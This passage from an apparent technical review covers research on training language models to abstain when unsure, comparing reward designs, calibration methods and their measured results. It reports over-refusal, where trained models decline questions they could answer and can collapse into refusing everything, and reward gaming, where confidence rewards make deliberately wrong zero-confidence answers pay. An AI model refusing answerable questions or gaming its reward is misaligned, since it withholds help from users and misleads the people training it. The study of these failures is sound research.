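Irrelevant documents made even the original model decline questions it could have answered, and R-Tuning nearly doubled these refusals. But R-Tuning also made the model decline more of the questions it couldn't answer. As a result, the share of responses that were right answers or proper refusals rose from 29.0% to 45.7%. Training with irrelevant documents raised it to 62.0%.

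When one document was useful, the original model did best, at 86.3%, compared with 83.0% after R-Tuning and 78.7% after training with irrelevant documents. Zhou and colleagues explain that the trained models tend to decline questions outside their own knowledge even when a document contains the answer. The refusal labels were based on what the model knew by itself, so they are unsuitable for a system that can look things up.

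Training a model to admit ignorance could also interfere with its refusals of harmful requests, since Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal shift a model's internal activity in similar directions. When Yang and colleagues trained a chat model to admit ignorance, its earlier safety training didn't noticeably weaken. On 700 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, a GPT-4o judge rated 666 replies safe before the new training and 662 or 669 afterwards, depending on the method. It rated the rest controversial and none unsafe. Ratings of the model's help with tasks such as summarising and writing also hardly changed.

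Earlier training may affect how a model learns to admit ignorance. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70b-chat, the version saved during training with the lowest error on held-out examples tended to decline many questions it could answer, so they used the final version. They suspected that the model's original alignment training was responsible, but did not test this.

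## Rewarding a model for abstaining

Fine-tuning on refusals requires developers to label questions before training, and the labels go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the responses the model writes during training. Most work on rewarding abstention uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems.

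### Comparing responses to the same question

Declining is a good result on a question that the model nearly always gets wrong, and a poor one on a question that it nearly always gets right. GRPO therefore judges each response against the model's other attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes several responses to one question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A reward function scores each response.
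3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, by a limited amount each time.
5. The updated model writes the next groups of responses.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question: two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". A ternary reward gives each right answer 1, each wrong answer −1 and each "I don't know" 0. A binary reward gives each right answer 1 and every other response 0.

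| Response | Number | Ternary score | Compared with the average | Binary score | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.25 | 1 | +0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the ternary reward, the average is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. An abstention scores 0.25 above this average, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on this question. With the binary reward, the average is 0.25, and training discourages abstentions and errors equally. A binary reward can never favour abstaining, since even in a group with no right answers, every response scores 0 and training doesn't change the model's behaviour.

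### From the reward to a threshold

The abstention reward determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer −1. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Answering is better when 2p − 1 > r, so the threshold is

t = (1 + r)/2.

This is Chow's rule on another scale. A reward of 0 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a reward of 0.5 gives 0.75. The matching error penalty is λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 1 for the first reward and 3 for the second. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the threshold formula in reverse, so a developer who wants the threshold t should set the abstention reward to 2t − 1.

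GRPO applies the same threshold within each group. Let u be the share of responses that are right and v the share that are wrong. The average score is u − v + r·(1 − u − v), and abstentions score above it when

u/(u + v) < (1 + r)/2.

The left side is the share of attempted answers that are right. In the group of eight it is one third, so an abstention reward of 0 makes abstaining more likely. With a reward of −0.5, the threshold is 0.25, which is below one third, so training on the same group makes abstaining less likely.

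In practice, the abstention reward can have much less influence than this algebra suggests. Wu and colleagues put a different threshold in the prompt for each training question and set the reward to match, but the trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure partly to the division by the standard deviation. If a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 whether its reward is −0.5 or 0.5, because the division cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. The size of the abstention reward affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in their training runs.

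He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have dominated training. With these changes, raising the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with the rewards 1, 0 and −1 to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 retrieved web pages each. They tested the models on CRAG and on three sets not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require the model to combine several facts. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and a larger language model marked the answers.

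The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions averaged over the four sets.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Ternary reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The binary reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward produced 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, so it is better when the error penalty λ is above about 0.27. Compared with prompting alone, the ternary reward increased right answers and reduced selective risk from 59% to 30%. On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions, and abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%.

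Without documents, the models had less to learn from, and they changed mostly by abstaining more often. Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its abstentions rose from 14.8% to 48.5%, while its right answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's right answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it abstained on 68.5% of the questions.

Wei and colleagues rank methods by right answers minus wrong answers, which is the average of the reward they trained on. On MuSiQue, TruthRL scored between −0.6 and −7.7 in all four combinations of model and documents, while refusing every question would have scored 0. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, although answering raises its expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold the models learned on CRAG did not fully carry over to these harder questions.

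TruthRL abstained mostly on hard questions. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the binary-reward model answered nearly all of them wrongly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TruthRL declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the same problems, which is severe over-refusal on an unfamiliar task.

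Two of the variants show how much the scoring matters. In one, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question beforehand. If none was right, they gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 and every other response −1. This lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. In the other, they replaced the language model that marked training answers with a simple rule. The trained model then declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. This may be because the rule rejected right answers in unexpected wording, so the model was rewarded too rarely for answering.

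Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, and the last two columns show them converted into points scores.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

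They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 works best and a positive one encourages too much abstention. But their score uses λ = 1, the penalty that a reward of 0 implies. For an owner who considers an error three times as bad as an abstention on the points scale, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best, as the algebra predicts. Coverage varied by 18 percentage points across the three rewards, but Zhang and colleagues, who retrained TruthRL to compare it with thresholds, found that changing the reward barely affected its coverage.

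### Raising the reward step by step

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried more values of the reward for abstaining on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams, and the researchers added "I Don't Know" to the four options for each question. Each table cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

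| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

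At a reward of −0.5, neither model abstained. The theory predicts this, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, which is the threshold at that reward. As the reward rose above −0.5, both models abstained more often, but their coverage at the same reward was very different. At a reward of 0, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and Qwen answered more than four fifths.

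With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite refused every question, which earns 0.30 on average. Under the same reward, the version of Granite trained with a reward of 0 would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.32. A model that has learned to pick out the questions it can answer therefore earns hardly more than one that refuses them all, so the reward gives little incentive to preserve that skill.

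Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. The results for Qwen only partly support this. When trained with an abstention reward of 0, Qwen made as many errors as the untrained model and gave almost 10 percentage points fewer right answers. With a reward of 0.3, right answers fell by 17.4 points and wrong answers by 17.0, so the trained model is better than the untrained one only if λ is above about 1. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

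The method had no effect on abstention when the researchers used competition mathematics problems without answer options. Granite had declined only 0.03% of these before training. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an "I don't know", so the algorithm has almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong and never declined.

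To teach the model to say "I don't know", the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with that phrase. After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They count this as a success because it made about half as many errors as the untrained model. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, right answers fell by 31 percentage points and errors by 8, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 4. Choosing the refusals by R-Tuning's method did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. About 60% of those examples were refusals, and the researchers think the model could not recover from so many.

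### Weighting abstentions by difficulty

In two designs, the credit for an abstention depends on how the rest of the group performed. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that a fixed reward makes strong models stop abstaining, because an abstention scores below their high average, and makes weak models abstain on everything, because they so rarely answer correctly.

The threshold at least partly explains the first failure. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, r for an abstention and 0 for an error, the paper's derivation shows that an abstention's advantage turns negative when the share of attempts that are right exceeds r, which is also the point at which answering becomes the better choice. The second failure goes further than the threshold requires. When trained on mathematics problems with abstention rewards of 0.5 and above, Llama-3.1-8B reached 100% abstention, although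 it could solve some of the problems.

UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting the abstentions. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = v·(1 − d)/(d + v) − d·u/(u + v),

where u, v and d are the shares of responses that are right, wrong and abstentions. The first term favours abstaining when errors are common. The second discourages it when the model abstains often on questions it can answer. In the group of eight, γ is 0.42 and a right answer's advantage is 1.41, so an abstention gets 0.59, about twice its value under the ordinary ternary reward.

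On five mathematics tests, Llama trained with UCPO got 28.5% of its answers right, compared with 19.1% for the untrained model and 18.0% to 24.9% for models trained with fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The UCPO model declined to answer 39% of the questions. With UCPO, developers don't need to tune a reward, but they also can't choose the threshold for abstaining. In a group with six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, γ is 0.33, so training still encourages abstention even though six of the seven answers were right. A developer who considers errors only slightly worse than abstentions would want training to discourage abstention in this case.

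*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the ternary reward and the ordinary advantages, then adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention, where q is the share of attempted answers that are right. In the group of eight, q is one third, so an abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The threshold stays at 0.5 because an abstention's advantage already changes sign there, and the added term only makes it more positive when q is below 0.5 and more negative when q is above it.

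The abstention term is added after the advantages are calculated because putting it into the reward would change the group average. On hard questions, a higher abstention reward raises that average, so training reinforces the few right answers less. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points when the term was put into the reward.

Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench using F1, a score that combines the share of refusals that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. For Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 data sets, with average accuracy almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). This is weak evidence that the extra term helps, because two equally good methods would each win about half the data sets by chance, and the researchers trained each model only once.

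### Saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" gives the user nothing to act on. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for also explaining why a question has no answer. For example, a problem may ask for the value of x² + y without defining y. If the model declines such a question, it earns 0.3, and it earns another 0.7 if a second model judges that it has correctly named what is missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1.

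These rewards teach the model to detect faulty questions, not gaps in its own knowledge. If it can't solve an answerable problem, a wild guess costs nothing and admitting ignorance costs a point. Let ε be the probability that the question is unanswerable, p the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and s the expected reward for declining an unanswerable one. Declining is then better when

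ε > (1 + p)/(1 + p + s).

With p = 0.5, the model should decline only if it is at least 60% sure that the question is faulty, assuming it can name the fault. If it can't, s falls to 0.3 and the threshold rises to 83%.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples, then trained it with GRPO on a set of questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. On their own test set, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share for which it correctly named what was missing rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. The figures for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, were 52.2% and 46.5%.

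The refusal rate on answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on those questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to decline still lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The penalty for refusing answerable questions limited this loss. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones.

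### Giving up partway through

Models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before reaching a wrong answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model abstain at any point in its reasoning. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount in between. At each token, the system estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, and it abstains when that estimate falls below the reward for abstaining.

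The model needs no retraining. The estimate comes from a probe that the researchers train on every position in finished solutions, so the method is selective answering with a check at every token.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule earns at least as much as never abstaining, and at least as much as deciding from the question alone. The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose the chance of success is 20% and the abstention reward is 0.3, but a few more lines of reasoning would reveal whether the chance is really 80% or zero. Abstaining now earns 0.3, while continuing and then deciding earns 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.425 on average. The rule is optimal if the underlying model already chooses its reasoning steps as well as possible, which no current model does.

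The gains were largest on hard problems. Phi-3-mini, a small model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the system abstained on 90% of them, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before the reasoning began or at one fixed point near its start. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 43% of the problems, the figures were 91% and 75%. On average, the system stopped within the first half of the solution, so it also saved much of the computation that checking finished answers would have required.

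## Why reward training can end in refusing everything or answering everything

A system with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right should answer when that chance is above λ/(1 + λ) and abstain otherwise. Trained models often follow a cruder rule. For example, Granite declined none of its exam questions under one reward setting and all of them under another. A model that refuses everything scores 0 on the points scale, when it could score more by answering only the questions it is most likely to get right.

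Chow's rule describes the best policy, but reinforcement learning has to reach it through small changes to the model's weights, each based on the latest batch of responses. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how these changes can lead a model to refuse questions it can answer.

### A gate that closes on every question

Suppose the model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number the network computes from the question. At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −7 about once in a thousand. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. An answer earns m = p − (1 − p)·λ on average, so the expected score is σ(v)·m, and its slope with respect to v is

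σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · m.

Training moves v in proportion to this slope. The sign of m gives the right direction, but the product of the other two factors shrinks as the gate closes. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. A model that rarely answers provides almost no evidence about what reward its answers would earn.

Developers often include a safeguard against such drift. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model, using a measure called KL divergence. If the penalty has weight β and the original gate value was v₀, its pull on v is

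β · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · (v₀ − v).

The same two factors appear again, so the pull towards the original model fades along with the reward signal.

The KL penalty for refusing everything is also small. At λ = 4.5, a model that answers 88% of questions and gets 55% of its answers right loses about 1.3 points per question. If it refuses everything, it loses only the KL penalty of about 2.1·β, which is 0.02 points at β = 0.01. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range for β, so the penalty can't make answering everything the better choice. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but standard training uses the other direction.

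A closed gate is correct for a question that the model usually gets wrong. It does harm when it also closes on questions the model knows, and in the systems that Che and colleagues analyse, this requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below the threshold t.
- The questions share the parameters that set the gate, and the signal that tells questions apart has a limited range.
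- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Sharing can lead the model to refuse questions it should answer. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. At λ = 4.5 the threshold is 0.82, so it should answer only the easier half. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. Training therefore quickly lowers v for every question, because the gain on hard questions outweighs the loss on easy ones. To keep answering the easy questions, the model has to learn to separate them from the hard ones, but by then the gate has almost closed and the signal for learning the difference is weak. If every question had its own v, each would settle close to the right decision.

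Che and colleagues simulated a gate with these two kinds of question and a noisy signal of each question's kind. With a strong signal, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions and earned 0.199 points per question. When the trained gate always took its more likely choice, it answered none.

As refusals spread, the average reward in the training log rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like steady improvement. A developer has to track coverage as well to notice the collapse.

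### Refusing questions the model can answer

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing policy. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that the model would answer.

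The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, across three training runs. In every run, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training when the researchers forced it to answer.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward updates from the hard questions, which the model usually got wrong, and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had therefore caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the same step in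 the control run, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B started out answering less often. With refusal available, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its gate still collapsed by step 10 and stayed almost closed for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median probability of answering well-known questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many of them.

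The theory allows for this late recovery. The signal that separates easy from hard questions keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery can take far longer than the collapse. A developer who stopped after a few hundred steps would see only the refusals. But the 7B result comes from a single run, and the researchers built the question mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. The experiments therefore show that collapse can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens with ordinary training data.

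### How normalisation erases the penalty

In these experiments, Che and colleagues compared each score with an average but left out ordinary GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so that the division couldn't have caused the collapse. The division creates a separate problem, which is easiest to see in a group of eight responses with one answer and seven abstentions.

| The one answer | Score | Difference from the group average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
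|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 9 | −9 | −7.88 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty moves the wrong answer's reward further from the average, but it raises the standard deviation by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. In a group of G responses, dividing the distance from the average by the standard deviation always gives plus or minus √(G − 1). Training therefore has the same effect as if λ were 1, whatever penalty the developer chose. He and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions.

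The learned threshold therefore moves to 1/2 once answers are rare enough that a group seldom contains more than one. At λ = 4.5 the intended threshold is 0.82, so the model should decline any question on which its chance of being right is between 0.50 and 0.82. Training instead makes it more likely to answer these questions. At a 70% chance, an answer loses 0.65 points on average under the intended score, but its average advantage after the division is +1.06.

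When answers are common, the division changes the size of the updates but usually not their direction. Training then discourages answering these in-between questions until answers become rare, after which it encourages answering again. If each question had its own gate, the answer rate would settle at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size. Raising the penalty would do little to increase abstentions on these questions.

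Some GRPO variants discard groups in which every response has the same score and sample replacements. This doesn't prevent the collapse. When the model answers once in a thousand times, about 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the system must generate more than a hundred groups, on average, to get one it can use. Che and colleagues prove that the expected push from the reward, per response generated, is the same whether or not these groups are discarded.

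Exact calculation and an experiment that trained a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen language model both confirmed that the penalty stops affecting the updates when answers are rare. The updates were then the same at λ = 1, 4 and 9. The test was not repeated with a fully trained model.

### A switch at the model's own accuracy

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict from a model's starting accuracy whether it will keep answering. If a model gets a share p of its answers right, answering breaks even on average at

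λ = p/(1 − p).

Training should favour answering when the penalty is below this threshold and abstaining when it is above. The formula is Chow's rule applied once to the average question, and is equivalent to the first of Che's conditions for a model that answers everything.

They tested it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Before training, the model answered 70.1% of them correctly, so the predicted switch was at a penalty of λ = 2.34. The model wrote either a number or "I don't know" on its final line. They trained it for 100 steps at each penalty, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

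| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Runs | Share of held-out problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 2% |
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

Changing the penalty mainly switched the model between answering nearly everything and refusing nearly everything, and no penalty in the table made it decide well question by question. At penalties below 2.34, it still answered most of the problems where its success rate before training was under the threshold. At 2.93, it was slightly selective, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and 1% of the others. At 9.38, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts.

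At a penalty of 2.93, the model was predicted to switch to refusing, but it kept answering because the prediction uses accuracy before training, and accuracy rose during training. At this penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing once the model gets 75% of its answers right, and it passed that level within 40 steps. At a penalty of 9.38, it needed to get 90% right, but its accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering.

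The rise in accuracy came mainly from practice, which made the model better at the problems. Declining hard problems can also raise this kind of accuracy, but here it rose to 79% even at λ = 0.59, where the model declined almost nothing.

Just above the switch, each training step makes answers rarer but also improves those that remain. The result therefore depends on whether accuracy passes the threshold while the model still answers often. If it does, the model starts answering more again. If the model stops answering first, it has no answers left to improve. A model can get better at arithmetic with practice, but practising one obscure fact seldom teaches it another, so accuracy may be less likely to pass the threshold in time on factual questions like those Che and colleagues used.

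Bottman and Oblomkov used a logic task to isolate the effect of improvement. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. It got a fixed reward for claiming that the conclusion followed, even without a proof. When the conclusion didn't follow, the model could get a different reward by listing everything that did, but only if a program accepted the list. The fixed reward corresponds to the reward for abstaining, because the model can get it without risk.

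In a control, the researchers rewarded lists at random, at the same rate as the starting model had produced valid ones. This kept the expected reward the same at the start, but writing better lists did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs, the fixed reward was initially higher than the expected reward for attempting a problem. Five of the nine models rewarded for valid lists were still attempting most problems at the end, while all nine rewarded at random had almost completely stopped attempting them.

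### Generous first, stricter later

A developer could start with a small penalty for errors, so that answering earns more reward on average than abstaining. Once the model has improved, the developer could raise the penalty, keeping it below p/(1 − p), where p is the model's current accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, this limit rises from 2.33 to 3.76.

Bottman and Oblomkov tried the schedule on a harder version of the logic task. In the first phase, they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised the success rate for lists from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a stricter reward, under which the original model would have earned 8% less by attempting a list than by taking the fixed sum. In three runs, the improved model's attempt rate on the relevant problems stayed at or above 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. When they trained the original model with the stricter reward from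 the start, its attempt rate fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to between 20% and 47%.

They didn't test the schedule on abstention. On the logic problems they measured, attempting an answer was always the right choice, but a model trained to admit ignorance should decline some questions. The grade-school run that avoided collapse at λ = 2.93 declined very few of the questions it was likely to get wrong. So the schedule could prevent mass refusal without teaching the model which questions to refuse.

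### Why TruthRL did not collapse

The results that Jha and colleagues reported for exam questions also fit the comparison between starting accuracy and threshold. Granite got 48% of its answers right before training. After training, it answered nearly everything at thresholds below that figure and refused most questions at thresholds above it. Qwen started at 71%, above every threshold they tried, and never refused most of the questions. This pattern is close to what the switch implies, although Jha and colleagues didn't set out to test that prediction and their test set was small.

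TruthRL used a ternary reward with λ = 1 and still answered about three quarters of the CRAG questions. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this is consistent with their theory. First, at λ = 1, dividing by the standard deviation can't distort the penalty, because the penalty it substitutes is also 1. Second, the model may have been accurate enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. The CRAG results narrowly support the second reason, since Llama with retrieved documents got about 53% of its answers right before training, just above the 50% threshold. Pan and colleagues' method starts from the same ternary reward, so the first reason applies to it too.

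TruthRL's results without documents are harder to explain. Llama began with 38% of its answers right across the four test sets, well below the threshold. Yet training didn't make it refuse everything, and the answers it learned to withhold were mostly wrong. Its accuracy may have been higher on the training questions. The model could also write at length before refusing, which may have let it separate questions better than a gate at the first token. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. Free text doesn't always prevent a collapse, since the model that declined 99% of the grade-school problems also used it.

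Even a penalty of 1 for wrong answers can be high enough to make a model refuse more. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, uses λ = 1, and only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025. Che and colleagues infer from this that training at least 33 of those models on such questions would at first push them towards refusal. They assume that each model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, which may not be true of models that refuse for other reasons.

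### Always answer, and report a confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, so every response contains an answer that can be marked right or wrong. Once deployed, the system answers only when c is high enough.

The reward for the reported confidence c is the Brier score, 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when c equals p, the true chance of being right. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and reporting 1 earns 0.70. The slope of the expected score is 2(p − c), which shrinks only as c approaches p.

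A reward based only on the Brier score favors a deliberately wrong answer over an uncertain one. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, giving its best answer and reporting 0.4 confidence earns 0.76 on average, while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0 earns a full point. Developers therefore need to add a reward for correctness.

Damani, Puri and colleagues had already trained models with such a combination in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), under the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the model reports its confidence honestly (c = p), the expected reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. But the incentive is weak for hard questions, because raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward. Che and colleagues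 recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. In their own tests they gave it twice as much, so the same improvement adds almost 0.06.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The table gives two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random.

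| Training reward and confidence score | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
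| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage for deciding when to abstain on HotpotQA is smaller than the calibration figures suggest, because an owner can recalibrate scores but can't easily fix their order. Token probability ranked the answers slightly better there. RLCR did better on the unfamiliar datasets, but its stated confidence was still off by 0.21 on average, so an owner who wanted 90% accuracy would have to check the threshold against marked answers rather than simply set it at 0.9.

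Prompting a model to reason about its uncertainty accounts for little of the gain. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this reasoning, its error rose to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's.

Che and colleagues tested their version on the mixture that had made the 1.5B model refuse everything. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A probe on the model's internal state produced the confidence score, so these runs don't show that confidence stated in words would work equally well.

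### Rewards that a model can game

A reward for confidence can bring refusal back in the form of deliberately wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied when such answers earn a higher reward than honest attempts. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier term in RLCR. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p·(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of being right, and this is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right then loses 0.12 points on average by trying, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero.

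The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed. The table shows the accuracy of the model's answers.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
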